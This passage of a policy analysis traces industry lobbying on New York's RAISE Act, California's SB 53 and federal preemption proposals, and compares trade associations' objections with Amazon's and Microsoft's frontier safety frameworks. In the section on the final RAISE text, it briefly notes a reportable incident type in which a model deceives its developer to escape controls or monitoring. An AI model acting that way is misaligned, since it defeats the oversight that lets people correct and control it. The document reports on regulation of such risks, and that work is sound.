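Whether Amazon or Microsoft lobbied directly on RAISE is unconfirmed. Neither company has a public letter on the bill comparable to the associations'. The next records to check are the lobbying reports for May and June 2025, when the legislature amended and passed the bill, and for November and December, when Hochul's office was considering it. A search should include both bill numbers, S6953 in the Senate and A6453 in the Assembly. New York treats an attempt to influence the governor's decision on a bill as lobbying, so a company that waited until the autumn to lobby should still have reported it.

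Some companies may have influenced the bill too early to appear in these records. Assembly Member Alex Bores, who sponsored RAISE with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, told Transformer that the companies most affected had received an early draft in about October 2024 and a second draft that December. He said some gave "very substantive engagement", but did not name them. Amazon or Microsoft could have been among them, which Bores's office may be able to confirm. Bores also said that companies' failure to live up to the spirit of their 2023 White House commitments had motivated the bill.

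### The investors' campaign

Much of the known spending against RAISE came from a different part of the industry. The American Innovators Network is a coalition of AI start-ups and venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*. Transformer found that the network signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York in 2025. One contract included plans to recruit local people as advocates and organise petitions.

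The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. Almost $60,000 of that went on Google advertisements about RAISE, which Google showed more than six million times. These are the most precise figures available for any group that fought the bill. There is no evidence that Amazon or Microsoft paid for any of the network's work, and the network told legislators that the bills would consolidate power for "big tech".

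The AI Alliance ran a smaller campaign. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, put its cost at between $17,000 and $25,000 from 23 November. The members Field named include Meta, IBM, Intel and Oracle, along with several universities, but not Amazon or Microsoft.

Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, paid for advertisements against Bores, who was running for Congress. One person who had seen Hochul's proposal guessed that the committee had frightened the governor. Hochul's spokesperson denied that campaign donations affect government decisions. Donors on both sides were courting Hochul at the time. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser in October that brought in nearly $250,000 for her re-election. Dayen reported in The American Prospect on fundraisers by Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who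 opposed the bill.

### The governor's rewrite

Hochul sent for the bill in the second week of December, which gave her ten days, excluding Sundays, to act on it. Her office then returned a draft that crossed out every line of RAISE and replaced it with California's SB 53, almost word for word. Lapowsky broke the story for Transformer in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, quoting a source who described the message to legislators as "Take it or leave it." Several news outlets then obtained or viewed the draft, and their accounts agree on its main terms.

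The sponsors had wanted a stronger law than California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that a veto looked likely if neither side compromised. The legislature eventually accepted California's text as the base and won some additions.

| Term | Passed in June | Governor's proposal in December | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing power for training | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
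| Release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Models distilled from frontier models | Covered if computing cost was over $5 million | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Safety document | Must describe protections that would appropriately reduce risk | Describes the developer's general approach | Describes "in detail" how the developer handles risks |
| Incidents to report | Evidence of increased risk, even before any harm | Mostly incidents that have caused harm | Mostly incidents that have caused harm |
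| Usual time to report | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the 72-hour reporting deadline as a significant victory for the legislature, but the narrower definition of an incident makes that victory less impressive. Under the June text, a developer would have had to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The amendment published by the New York State Senate uses SB 53's rule instead, under which theft counts only if it results in death or injury. Two of the other three kinds of incident also require actual harm, while the third covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic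 risk. New York will often learn of a disaster sooner than California, but it gave up most of the early warnings that RAISE would have required.

The new office in the Department of Financial Services may prove to be the more valuable addition. It can make rules, including further reporting requirements, and California's law gives no agency a comparable power, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers must pay for the office's work.

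San Francisco Public Press counted 455 lines in the amendment, more than twice the length of the law it replaced, and found that the provisions taken from California's SB 53 match the original by about 95%. That figure covers only the borrowed provisions. The registration system, the fees and the office's rule-making power are New York's own.

Some published comparisons confuse different versions of the bill. Cooley lists audits and whistleblower protections among the provisions the amendment removed from RAISE, but the legislature had already taken both out in the spring, before it passed the bill. A reader relying on Cooley would wrongly credit the associations with winning both removals from Hochul, when the removals may not have been victories for the associations at all. Field reported that Hochul had lengthened the deadline for reporting incidents, which was true of the December proposal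 but not of the final deal.

### Who asked for California's wording

Tech:NYC is the only trade association known to have asked specifically for this outcome. Its president, Julie Samuels, said Hochul and the sponsors could "streamline" New York's rules with a framework that California was already implementing, in a statement to City & State that Route Fifty republished. Dayen also cites a New York Times report in which a Tech:NYC representative said the group wanted RAISE closer to California's law. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies and start-ups had been urging the same change, but did not name them.

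NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress did not get the veto they had asked for, but they still gained a good deal. Their main complaint was that developers would be punished for misuse they could not predict. The final law penalises a large developer for failing to publish or send required documents, making misleading statements, failing to report incidents or breaking its own safety framework. It no longer penalises a developer for releasing a model without adequate safeguards, unless the company had promised those safeguards in its framework. Hochul's signing memorandum, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), made a further small concession by allowing developers to explain the limits of their knowledge when reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated party had modified.

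The order of events suggests that Tech:NYC had some influence. It asked for alignment with California's approach, Hochul then proposed it, and Gounardes confirmed to San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office had insisted on it. But Gounardes recalled pressure from venture capitalists during the talks, especially Andreessen Horowitz, and did not single out Tech:NYC. Hochul also had her own reasons to prefer a text that another Democratic governor had already signed, particularly when President Trump was trying to stop states from regulating AI.

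Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's draft also went further than Tech:NYC had wanted, and that the group had told legislators it preferred some of RAISE's language to SB 53's. Tech:NYC declined to comment, so it is not clear which parts it preferred.

Amazon funded Tech:NYC in 2025 and Microsoft did in the year to June 2024, which links each company indirectly to the best-documented request for the rewrite. Google and Meta also fund Tech:NYC, and Bloomberg Government's reporting suggests they are more likely sources of pressure on this bill than Amazon or Microsoft.

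### Tech:NYC's change of position

On the day Hochul signed RAISE, Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". Six months earlier it had said that RAISE would squander New York's lead in AI. Circumstances had changed in between, so the shift does not prove that the first objection was insincere. In June there was no California law to copy, since Wiener did not add safety frameworks to SB 53 until July. By December the largest developers had to prepare for California's law anyway, so a matching law in New York would cost them little extra.

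Tech:NYC had also said in June that it supported rules on safety, transparency and accountability. It welcomed the final version, which suggests that it meant this, at least as far as accepting compulsory safety frameworks and incident reports. The final version even requires some paperwork that the June version didn't, including a report with each new model and regular summaries of the risks from models that a developer uses internally. The June version's ban on risky releases, its larger fines and the prospect of different rules in each state are therefore more plausible reasons for the group's opposition than paperwork alone.

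The group's argument about start-ups looks weaker in hindsight. Replacing the spending test with a revenue test helped companies that had spent over $100 million on training but earned less than $500 million a year, and few start-ups fit that description. The final law also gave some duties to every developer that trains a model above the computing threshold, including any that spend less than $100 million and would have had no duties under the June text. The fines for breaking those duties apply only to large developers, so the change may not affect small ones much.

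The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for start-ups, was less satisfied than Tech:NYC, which had just praised RAISE for reducing the patchwork of state laws. In the *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the network's executive director, Vanessa Day, thanked Hochul for amendments that recognised the needs of "Little Tech", but complained that RAISE still added to that patchwork.

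## Comparing the associations' objections with the companies' pledges

Tech:NYC welcomed a version of RAISE that still required companies to publish safety frameworks, so the frameworks were probably not its main objection. To check whether the same is true of the associations that fought SB 53, a researcher can go through the bill practice by practice and compare each objection with the member company's pledges. An objection to the practice itself is hard to reconcile with a pledge to follow it. An objection to a fine or a deadline is much easier to reconcile, and an objection to something the company never promised doesn't conflict with its pledges.

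State laws and company pledges overlap a good deal. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's analysis covering the period to June 2026, found that the bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. An association that opposes such a law can easily appear to oppose what its own members do.

### What Microsoft and Amazon promise

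The companies' pledges, like the bills, changed over time. In August 2024, when CalChamber's coalition was urging legislators to reject SB 1047, neither Amazon nor Microsoft had published a safety framework, and both had made only the White House and Seoul pledges. Both companies published frameworks in February 2025. Microsoft's first version was still in force when BSA wrote about SB 53 that August, and Microsoft published a revised version in February 2026. Amazon does not seem to have replaced its framework.

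Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with difficult general tests in subjects such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and planning. It runs these tests during and after training, before release, and at least every six months. A model that shows frontier capabilities then gets a deeper assessment, in which testers try to draw out everything it can do, for example by training it further or connecting it to other software. They rate its risk as low, medium, high or critical for dangers such as helping to make weapons. A model rates high if it gives someone with a science or engineering education meaningful help in developing and delivering a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Microsoft promises not to release a model rated high or critical until safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or low, and to pause both development and release if it can't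 reduce the risk enough.

Amazon's system is simpler, with one threshold for each of three dangers: weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A model reaches the weapons threshold if it could enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. Amazon tests a model's maximum capabilities and then its safeguards. It promises not to deploy a model that is over a threshold until the safeguards work, but does not promise to stop developing it. METR found the same difference when it compared twelve companies' frameworks, listing Microsoft but not Amazon among those with conditions for halting development.

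The table compares both companies' current frameworks with SB 53 as Newsom signed it.

| Practice | Microsoft (February 2026) | Amazon (February 2025) | SB 53's requirement for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Published; reviews it at least yearly and publishes material changes within 30 days | Published; reviews it at least yearly | Publish it, review it at least yearly, and publish material changes with reasons within 30 days |
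| Capability thresholds | Four risk levels each for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy; none yet for loss of control or manipulation | One threshold each for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Describe how the company defines and assesses its own thresholds |
| Outside assessment | Qualified third parties, in ways that suit the model's risk | Specialist firms and academics help to test models | Describe the approach to using third parties, and report how far they were involved with each new model |
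| Securing model weights | Encryption and restricted access, with stronger measures for riskier models | Encryption, hardware security tokens and restricted access | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights |
| Incident reporting | Reports to regulators and affected customers "as appropriate" | Internal response procedures; no promise to report to a regulator | Report to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
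| Whistleblower channels | Anonymous channel for all employees; protection from retaliation | General encouragement to raise concerns; no anonymous channel mentioned | Anonymous channel with monthly updates for staff who handle serious risks; protection from retaliation |
| Following the framework | Executives approve releases; internal audit and board oversight | Senior leaders review test results and decide on release | A legal duty, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |

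At the time of BSA's letter, Microsoft's promises were weaker on two of these practices. It said it would involve outside experts "as appropriate", without saying who would decide, and its promise to report incidents to regulators appears to be new in the 2026 version. Microsoft already offered employees an anonymous channel. Amazon's framework did not include one, though the company may have one under another policy.

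Amazon has provided some evidence that it follows its published framework. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) tested one of the company's most capable reasoning models for all three dangers. They used automated tests, attempts by experts to misuse the model, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Amazon had already published a similar report on its Premier model. It also bases its account of AI risks on its own framework in *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission on the website of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. These documents show that Amazon runs the tests and publishes results, but its own staff wrote them, so they are weaker evidence that the tests are good enough.

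### Sorting the objections

Microsoft's clearest link to the lobbying on SB 53 is through BSA, and Amazon's is through CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet. BSA wrote about the July text, which still included audits. The other three groups' objections in the table come from their joint September letter.

| Practice | BSA's objection | CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet's objection | How the objections compare with the pledges |
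|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Detailed protocols could help attackers | Developers should not have to disclose sensitive information or justify redactions | BSA opposed a practice Microsoft already followed, though in a more detailed form; the others opposed the terms of enforcement |
| Capability thresholds | Definitions of risk are too vague to measure models against | The bill should cover risky models whatever the developer's size | BSA opposed enforcing vague terms; the others disagreed about who should be covered |
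| Outside assessment | Yearly audits are premature | None; the audits had already gone | Microsoft had never pledged outside audits |
| Securing model weights | None to security itself, only to publishing details of it | None | No conflict over the practice |
| Incident reporting | Definition too broad; 15 days too short | 15 days too inflexible | Neither company had pledged to report incidents to a regulator by a deadline |
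| Whistleblower channels | None | Existing law is enough | Amazon had not pledged an anonymous channel in its framework |
| Following the framework | None | Fines too high; no time to correct mistakes | The groups opposed the terms of enforcement |

BSA's opposition to outside audits is consistent with Microsoft's promise to involve outside experts, who test whether a model is dangerous. The auditors in the July text would have checked whether the company had followed its own framework, a job that Microsoft gives to internal auditors and its board. BSA recommended internal assessments instead, which is close to what Microsoft was already doing.

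Both companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would share information about risks with governments, but the promise didn't define an incident or set a deadline. The July text went much further, and would even have required developers to tell the state when a model first reached one of the danger thresholds in the developer's own framework. A company that set its thresholds low to get an early warning might have had to report sooner than a less careful competitor. The September text dropped this requirement.

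BSA asked the legislature for more precise thresholds than Microsoft had set for itself. It objected that the bill's definitions did not create "a measurable threshold". Microsoft had deliberately chosen qualitative thresholds, which depend on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", because they gave it "important flexibility". The bill was more exact in one respect, since it defined a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But vague wording is a bigger problem for a company when the attorney general can seek a fine over it than when the company interprets it itself. BSA's complaint is therefore reasonable as an objection to enforcement, but not as a criticism of vague thresholds in general.

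SIIA, which Amazon also funds, made a similar complaint. Paul Lekas, its head of public policy, told Stateline, which covers state government, that SB 53 was "overly prescriptive" but also "untethered to measurable standards". The second description is accurate because the bill let each developer choose its own standards, which also makes the first hard to accept.

The objection to the whistleblower provisions is harder to judge. CalChamber's coalition argued that California law already protected employees who reported illegal or unsafe conduct. But the governor's expert group, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, had pointed out that a company may break no law by releasing a model without following its own safety policy, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. SB 53 partly closed this gap by making it illegal for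 a large developer to break its own framework. Its special protections matter most when an employee sees a catastrophic danger that doesn't violate any rule. Microsoft's reporting channel is open to all its employees, while SB 53 protects only those responsible for dealing with serious safety risks. However, the law also protects those employees if they go to the attorney general or a federal authority, and Microsoft's promise is about reporting inside the company.

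Neither letter objected that a company should not have to follow its own framework. CalChamber's coalition asked the state to concentrate on "material failures to comply", which accepts that some failures deserve a penalty. Amazon's framework names the executives, including the chief security officer, who must be told when a model exceeds a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Amazon's framework with "significant detail on governance mechanisms". Detailed procedures make it easier to prove that a company broke them, so the coalition's request could have mattered a good deal to a company like Amazon.

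Both companies' strongest promise is not to release a model whose dangers they can't control. SB 53 has no equivalent, but the promise resembles the bans on risky releases in SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE, which the associations fought. As with the Seoul commitments, though, each company decides for itself whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### BSA's "roadmap" warning

The objection to publishing safety frameworks is the hardest to explain. The Business Software Alliance warned that making developers publish detailed safety protocols could create "a roadmap for bad actors to exploit", but Microsoft, one of its members, had put its own framework online six months earlier. OpenAI, another member, had published its first framework in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that says all its members now have one.

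BSA could reply that the July text asked for more detail than these companies had published. In its 2025 framework, Microsoft listed the subjects of its screening tests but not the tests themselves, and said it encrypted model weights but not how. The bill would also have required developers to explain how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments, a subject Microsoft did not discuss. A very precise account of what a company tests for and how it blocks misuse might show attackers what the company had missed. Microsoft was wary of this too, and promised to publish information about its models' capabilities and risk ratings with care to "minimize information hazards".

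SB 53's allowance for redactions addresses much of this concern. The September text lets a developer remove whatever it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. That should cover anything that would really help an attacker. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, confirms that the enacted law kept the allowance. The July text probably included it too, because the committee's list of later changes does not present it as new. BSA's letter doesn't mention redactions, which is a serious omission if the bill already allowed them.

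The allowance for redactions comes with conditions. When Microsoft publishes its framework voluntarily, it can leave out a dangerous detail without telling anyone. Under SB 53, it has to describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. The state could decide that a redaction was unnecessary and seek a fine. CalChamber's coalition objected to this in September, saying developers should not have to disclose sensitive information in the first place. This complaint is more convincing than BSA's because it concerns a burden the bill actually imposed.

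The coalition also quoted the governor's expert group on the dangers of disclosure, but the quotation only partly supports its case. The experts wrote that developers could safely publish general details about risks, especially risks already demonstrated elsewhere, and should take more care with "concrete vulnerabilities". SB 53 calls for a company's approach to managing risk, not a list of its models' known weaknesses. Amazon has published plenty of detail about its approach, including an appendix of nearly three pages that names the encryption standards it uses, several of its systems for detecting attackers, and the rules on which employees can reach sensitive data. BSA's letter does not name Amazon as a member, so the appendix isn't evidence of hypocrisy by BSA, but it suggests that a large cloud company can describe its security at length without thinking this helps attackers.

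BSA's warning was a weak criticism of SB 53, though it would have been reasonable about a bill that demanded full disclosure with no exceptions. In effect, BSA opposed a requirement to publish a more detailed version of a document that its member Microsoft had already published. Whether BSA's statements represent Microsoft's views is a separate question.

### Using a pledge to argue against a law

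In its August 2024 floor alert, CalChamber's coalition cited voluntary pledges in arguing against SB 1047. It told legislators that they should support a national approach to AI, and said many of its members had joined the White House commitments for that reason. It added that the federal government was already acting, and pointed to draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute.

The argument has some force. Legislators deciding whether to regulate should consider what companies already do, and a pledge made to the White House applies in every state. If most large developers were already testing their models and protecting their weights, a state law would add less safety than its supporters expected, while still adding paperwork and legal risk. The US government might also have been better able than California to judge risks such as biological weapons.

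Legislators couldn't rely on either of the coalition's examples as they could on a law, because no regulator could enforce the commitments and the institute's guidance was advisory. The coalition did not say which of its members had signed the commitments or whether they had kept them. Amazon and Microsoft were among the seven original signatories, but the alert named neither. Microsoft's membership of CalChamber in 2024 is unconfirmed.

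The coalition also cited the weaker of Amazon and Microsoft's two pledges, the White House commitments. Three months before the alert, both companies had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds. That promise was much closer to what SB 1047 required, but the alert doesn't mention it. The coalition may have chosen the White House commitments simply because they better suited an argument for national rules. If it had cited the Seoul commitments, legislators might have asked why developers objected so strongly to a law with a similar aim. Legislators could not yet have compared the bill with either company's framework, because neither would be published for another six months.

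The commitments don't support using them as a substitute for regulation. According to their text, the companies intended them to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, so the signatories expected regulation eventually. The coalition could fairly reply that it expected federal regulation, and that SB 1047's audits, shutdown duties and liability went far beyond anything its members had signed. But these are reasons to prefer a different law, and the pledges do little to show that developers don't need one.

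A pledge used in this way can also become less valuable to the public, because if legislators drop a bill on the strength of it, the pledge has helped the companies avoid a penalty for breaking it. This doesn't mean Amazon or Microsoft signed for that reason. A researcher should therefore record when a company made a pledge, who later cited it to legislators, and what they wanted in return.

### Practice and mandate

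A company can sincerely follow a practice and still oppose a law that requires it. For example, Microsoft might carry out one of its six-monthly screenings a week late because its staff are dealing with a cyberattack. That would have no legal penalty under a voluntary framework, but under SB 53 the company would have failed to follow its own framework, and the state could seek a fine. The fine should be small, but the law's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, not missed procedures. CalChamber's coalition had good reason to ask for a grace period for correcting minor violations, which the law does not provide.

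Enforcement can also make companies promise less. Because SB 53 holds large developers to the frameworks they write themselves, a cautious lawyer would advise a company to delete any promise it might not be able to keep, such as a fixed date for repeating a test. Companies might then keep their promises more reliably, but those promises could be less useful to the public.

A company that would accept one set of rules could also reasonably oppose fifty different ones. California and New York already have different deadlines for reporting incidents, and a company could face many more versions if other states wrote their own. Amazon and Microsoft both signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, so neither has rejected every formal set of rules. This defence is more convincing from an association that says which form of the rule it would accept than from one that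 objects to every form.

Anthropic argued the opposite in its letter supporting SB 53, saying that without a law, competition could push developers to "dial back" their safety programmes. Safety tests cost money and can delay a release, so even a company that wants to run them may cut back if its competitors don't run them, and those competitors may be thinking the same. If every developer has to publish and follow a framework, a careful company is less likely to lose ground to a careless one. On this view, companies that already do so have the most to gain from a legal requirement, which makes their associations' opposition harder to understand.

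Anthropic was making a prediction, not reporting cases in which companies had cut back. It also had an interest in binding its competitors to practices it already followed. And SB 53 offers less protection than the argument suggests, because it doesn't stop a company from weakening its framework. The company has to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days, but it can test less often or raise its thresholds. It can't legally keep a strong framework on its website while ignoring it.

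Microsoft's February 2026 revision gives some support to both sides. Microsoft wrote that it was responding to SB 53, RAISE and the European code. It added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks, although it has not yet set thresholds for either. Experts independent of the team building the model now decide whether to involve outside evaluators. Microsoft also now screens every model covered by the frontier rules in these laws. The European Union's default threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the computing threshold in Microsoft's 2025 framework. On these points, regulation seems to have strengthened the company's pledges.

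Microsoft weakened other promises. In 2025 it said it would repeat its deeper assessment of a model at least every six months. It now does so only if something material changes, which it says is in line with "emerging industry standards". It also used to discuss improvements to the framework every six months. It now does so at least every twelve, the minimum in SB 53, and says it made the change to match its regulatory obligations. The yearly review supports the worry that companies will treat a legal minimum as a target. The change to repeat assessments fits Anthropic's concern better, since a company that follows industry standards may do less when its competitors do less. SB 53 did not prevent either change, but if Microsoft is a large developer under the law, it had to publish any change that was material.

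For a company that intends to keep its promises, SB 53 mainly takes away the freedom to depart from them quietly and the certainty that an honest mistake won't lead to a fine. Wanting to avoid a fine is a respectable reason to oppose the bill, but a company that has asked the public to trust its framework will find it much harder to defend wanting the freedom to depart from it quietly. The associations' letters don't show which mattered more to their members. BSA's letter doesn't mention fines, and CalChamber's coalition dealt with them in only one section of its September letter.

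## Testing the call for a single federal standard

In 2024, CalChamber's coalition urged California's legislators to support a national approach to AI instead of SB 1047, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill would duplicate federal work. A company that had pledged to publish a safety framework could sincerely agree, but anyone who argues that frontier safety belongs in federal law ought to want a federal law. The associations' opposition to the state bills is consistent with their members' pledges if the associations went on to support binding federal duties, but not if they only asked Congress to stop the states from legislating.

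To test the call for a single federal standard, a researcher can record whether each federal proposal preempts state laws (displaces them with federal law), whether it imposes safety duties that a regulator can enforce, and what each association and hyperscaler said about it. The form of preemption also matters, because a federal "ceiling" stops states from going further than the federal law, while a "floor" overrides only weaker state laws. An association that praises a bill with both duties and a ceiling may want the ceiling and merely tolerate the duties, so its position on a bill with only one of the two is better evidence.

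### The 2025 moratorium

In the first half of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis first published by Lawfare, that the moratorium would have preempted state AI laws and replaced them with "essentially nothing", exempting only generally applicable laws, such as consumer protection laws that don't single out AI.

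Senate rules keep provisions that have little to do with the budget out of such bills. To get around this, the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium in June so that only states that complied with it could receive money from a federal broadband programme, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

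The moratorium fails the test because it combined broad preemption with no safety duties. Supporters could reply that it would have kept states from regulating while Congress wrote a proper standard. But ten years is a long pause, and companies already free of state rules would have had less reason to press Congress for federal ones.

The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. It linked the campaign to INCOMPAS, an internet and telecommunications association that all four companies belong to. This evidence matters most for Microsoft, because its membership of most of the associations that fought the state bills is unconfirmed. But the newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and a lobbyist "acting for" a company may work for the company itself or for an association it funds. The article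 therefore doesn't establish that Microsoft itself asked for the moratorium. The next records to check are the companies' federal lobbying reports for April to June 2025.

The campaign continued after the Senate vote. In August, Bloomberg Government reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules. Microsoft is listed under its own name as a supporter of an AI framework that Senator Ted Cruz put forward that September. The framework aimed in part to prevent burdensome state regulation, but the list doesn't show what Microsoft thought of each part. By November, Republicans in Congress were again circulating language to preempt the enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

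President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December that told a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed RAISE eight days later.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". TechNet responded that there was growing recognition that a federal framework was essential. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, also welcomed the recommendations but warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", as Broadband Breakfast reported. CCIA's support for a national standard therefore seems to depend on how strict it is.

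### The June 2026 draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft was the first serious proposal in Congress to combine safety duties with preemption. Obernolte had supported the moratorium. According to Bullock, Trahan agreed to work on the bill because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April.

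According to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), the draft bill would have required developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework, publish a safety report before deploying each new frontier model and report incidents to a federal centre, with penalties of $1 million per violation. It would also have required them to undergo audits by organisations that the centre licensed. Bullock found that the centre could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but that the draft did not make clear what would happen if the auditor found the developer's safeguards inadequate.

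In return, the draft would have preempted for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override Illinois's SB 315, a frontier safety law that includes audits, but Bullock lists SB 315, SB 53 and RAISE among the laws it would displace. The draft's wording supports Bullock's reading, because it defined development to include testing a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy.

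The clause would probably have reached much further than frontier safety. Bullock argues that courts would look at what a state law does, not just how legislators describe it. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law on chatbots for children if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

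The associations' reactions were warm but differed in what they praised:

- BSA (2026) called the draft "credible and substantive" and a "strong basis" for further work. It wanted to discuss the model definitions, the thresholds and the rules on audits and reporting, and its statement doesn't mention preemption.
- TechNet welcomed a discussion of "clear national rules" that would avoid a patchwork of conflicting state regulation. It took no position on any particular duty.
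- NetChoice applauded the federal standard but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing requirements that could expose trade secrets.
- The Information Technology Industry Council, or ITI, another association of technology companies, looked forward to working on "preemptive federal AI legislation", according to Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*.

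Of the associations, BSA acted most consistently with the call for a single federal standard. Ten months earlier it had opposed SB 53, partly because it considered outside audits premature, but it now welcomed a federal draft that would have required them twice a year. BSA may have been willing to accept audits from Congress but not from California, or it may have been polite about a draft it hoped to change. MLex's *US House AI framework draft offers 'strong basis' for talks, BSA says* (2026) names Microsoft and OpenAI as BSA members, so Microsoft was indirectly linked to the statement through current membership. Microsoft's own position on the draft is unconfirmed, as is Amazon's.

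NetChoice objected to audits themselves, rather than to which government would impose them, since NetChoice (2026) had called the audits in Illinois's bill an "impossible compliance burden" nine days earlier. ITI is further from passing the test. Shaw reports that ITI and its member companies had lobbied for a federal framework with voluntary safety standards, which would leave companies as free to break their pledges as before.

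ITI's charitable arm had also flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of meetings with Google, Nvidia, Dell and others. The aides returned four days before Obernolte and Trahan released the draft. The timing is weak evidence that the trip shaped the draft, because the two sponsors had already been negotiating for months.

### The FRONTIER Act and the bills of late 2026

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which contains several provisions that the associations had opposed in their letters on California's SB 53. It would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to hire an independent auditor each year to check that they had done so. It would also count any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt.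 BSA objected to almost exactly this rule in 2025, and California then dropped it. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk keeps the three exclusions that CalChamber's coalition had requested before they appeared in SB 53.

The bill would penalize developers up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its rules on transparency, reporting or verification, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. It would also require each "very large" developer to have a licensed verifier with access to its unredacted records at any time, and let the Commerce Department order the suspension of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

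Amazon and Microsoft easily pass the revenue test for the "very large" group, which is $5 billion over three years. To qualify, they would also need to have trained a model above the computing threshold and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same three years. The text counts capital spending that is "attributable" to development, so whether they qualify could depend on how regulators treated data centres that a company uses partly to train its own models and partly to serve cloud customers.

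The July bill's preemption clause covered fewer subjects than the June draft's. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office named SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets. Unlike the June version, the clause had no end date. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that it would take effect immediately, while the market for licensed verifiers would take years to set up.

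*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised the further problem that nothing in the bill tied the preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency rules, the ban on state laws could survive. The concern is reasonable because NetChoice had already argued, when it asked Hochul to veto RAISE, that requiring a company to describe its safety measures was unconstitutional. A court might decide that the preemption could not survive without the transparency rules, but a sentence in the bill could settle this in advance. An association that supports federal duties in exchange for preemption should not object to that sentence.

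TechNet responded to the bill by calling for "a federal framework for evaluating national security risks", which endorses federal evaluation but not necessarily audits or fines. Broadband Breakfast noted that CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill. This doesn't show that CCIA opposed it, since an association can be missing from a press release for many reasons. The organisations quoted included Fathom, which wants a competitive market of independent verifiers, according to Capitol Releases.

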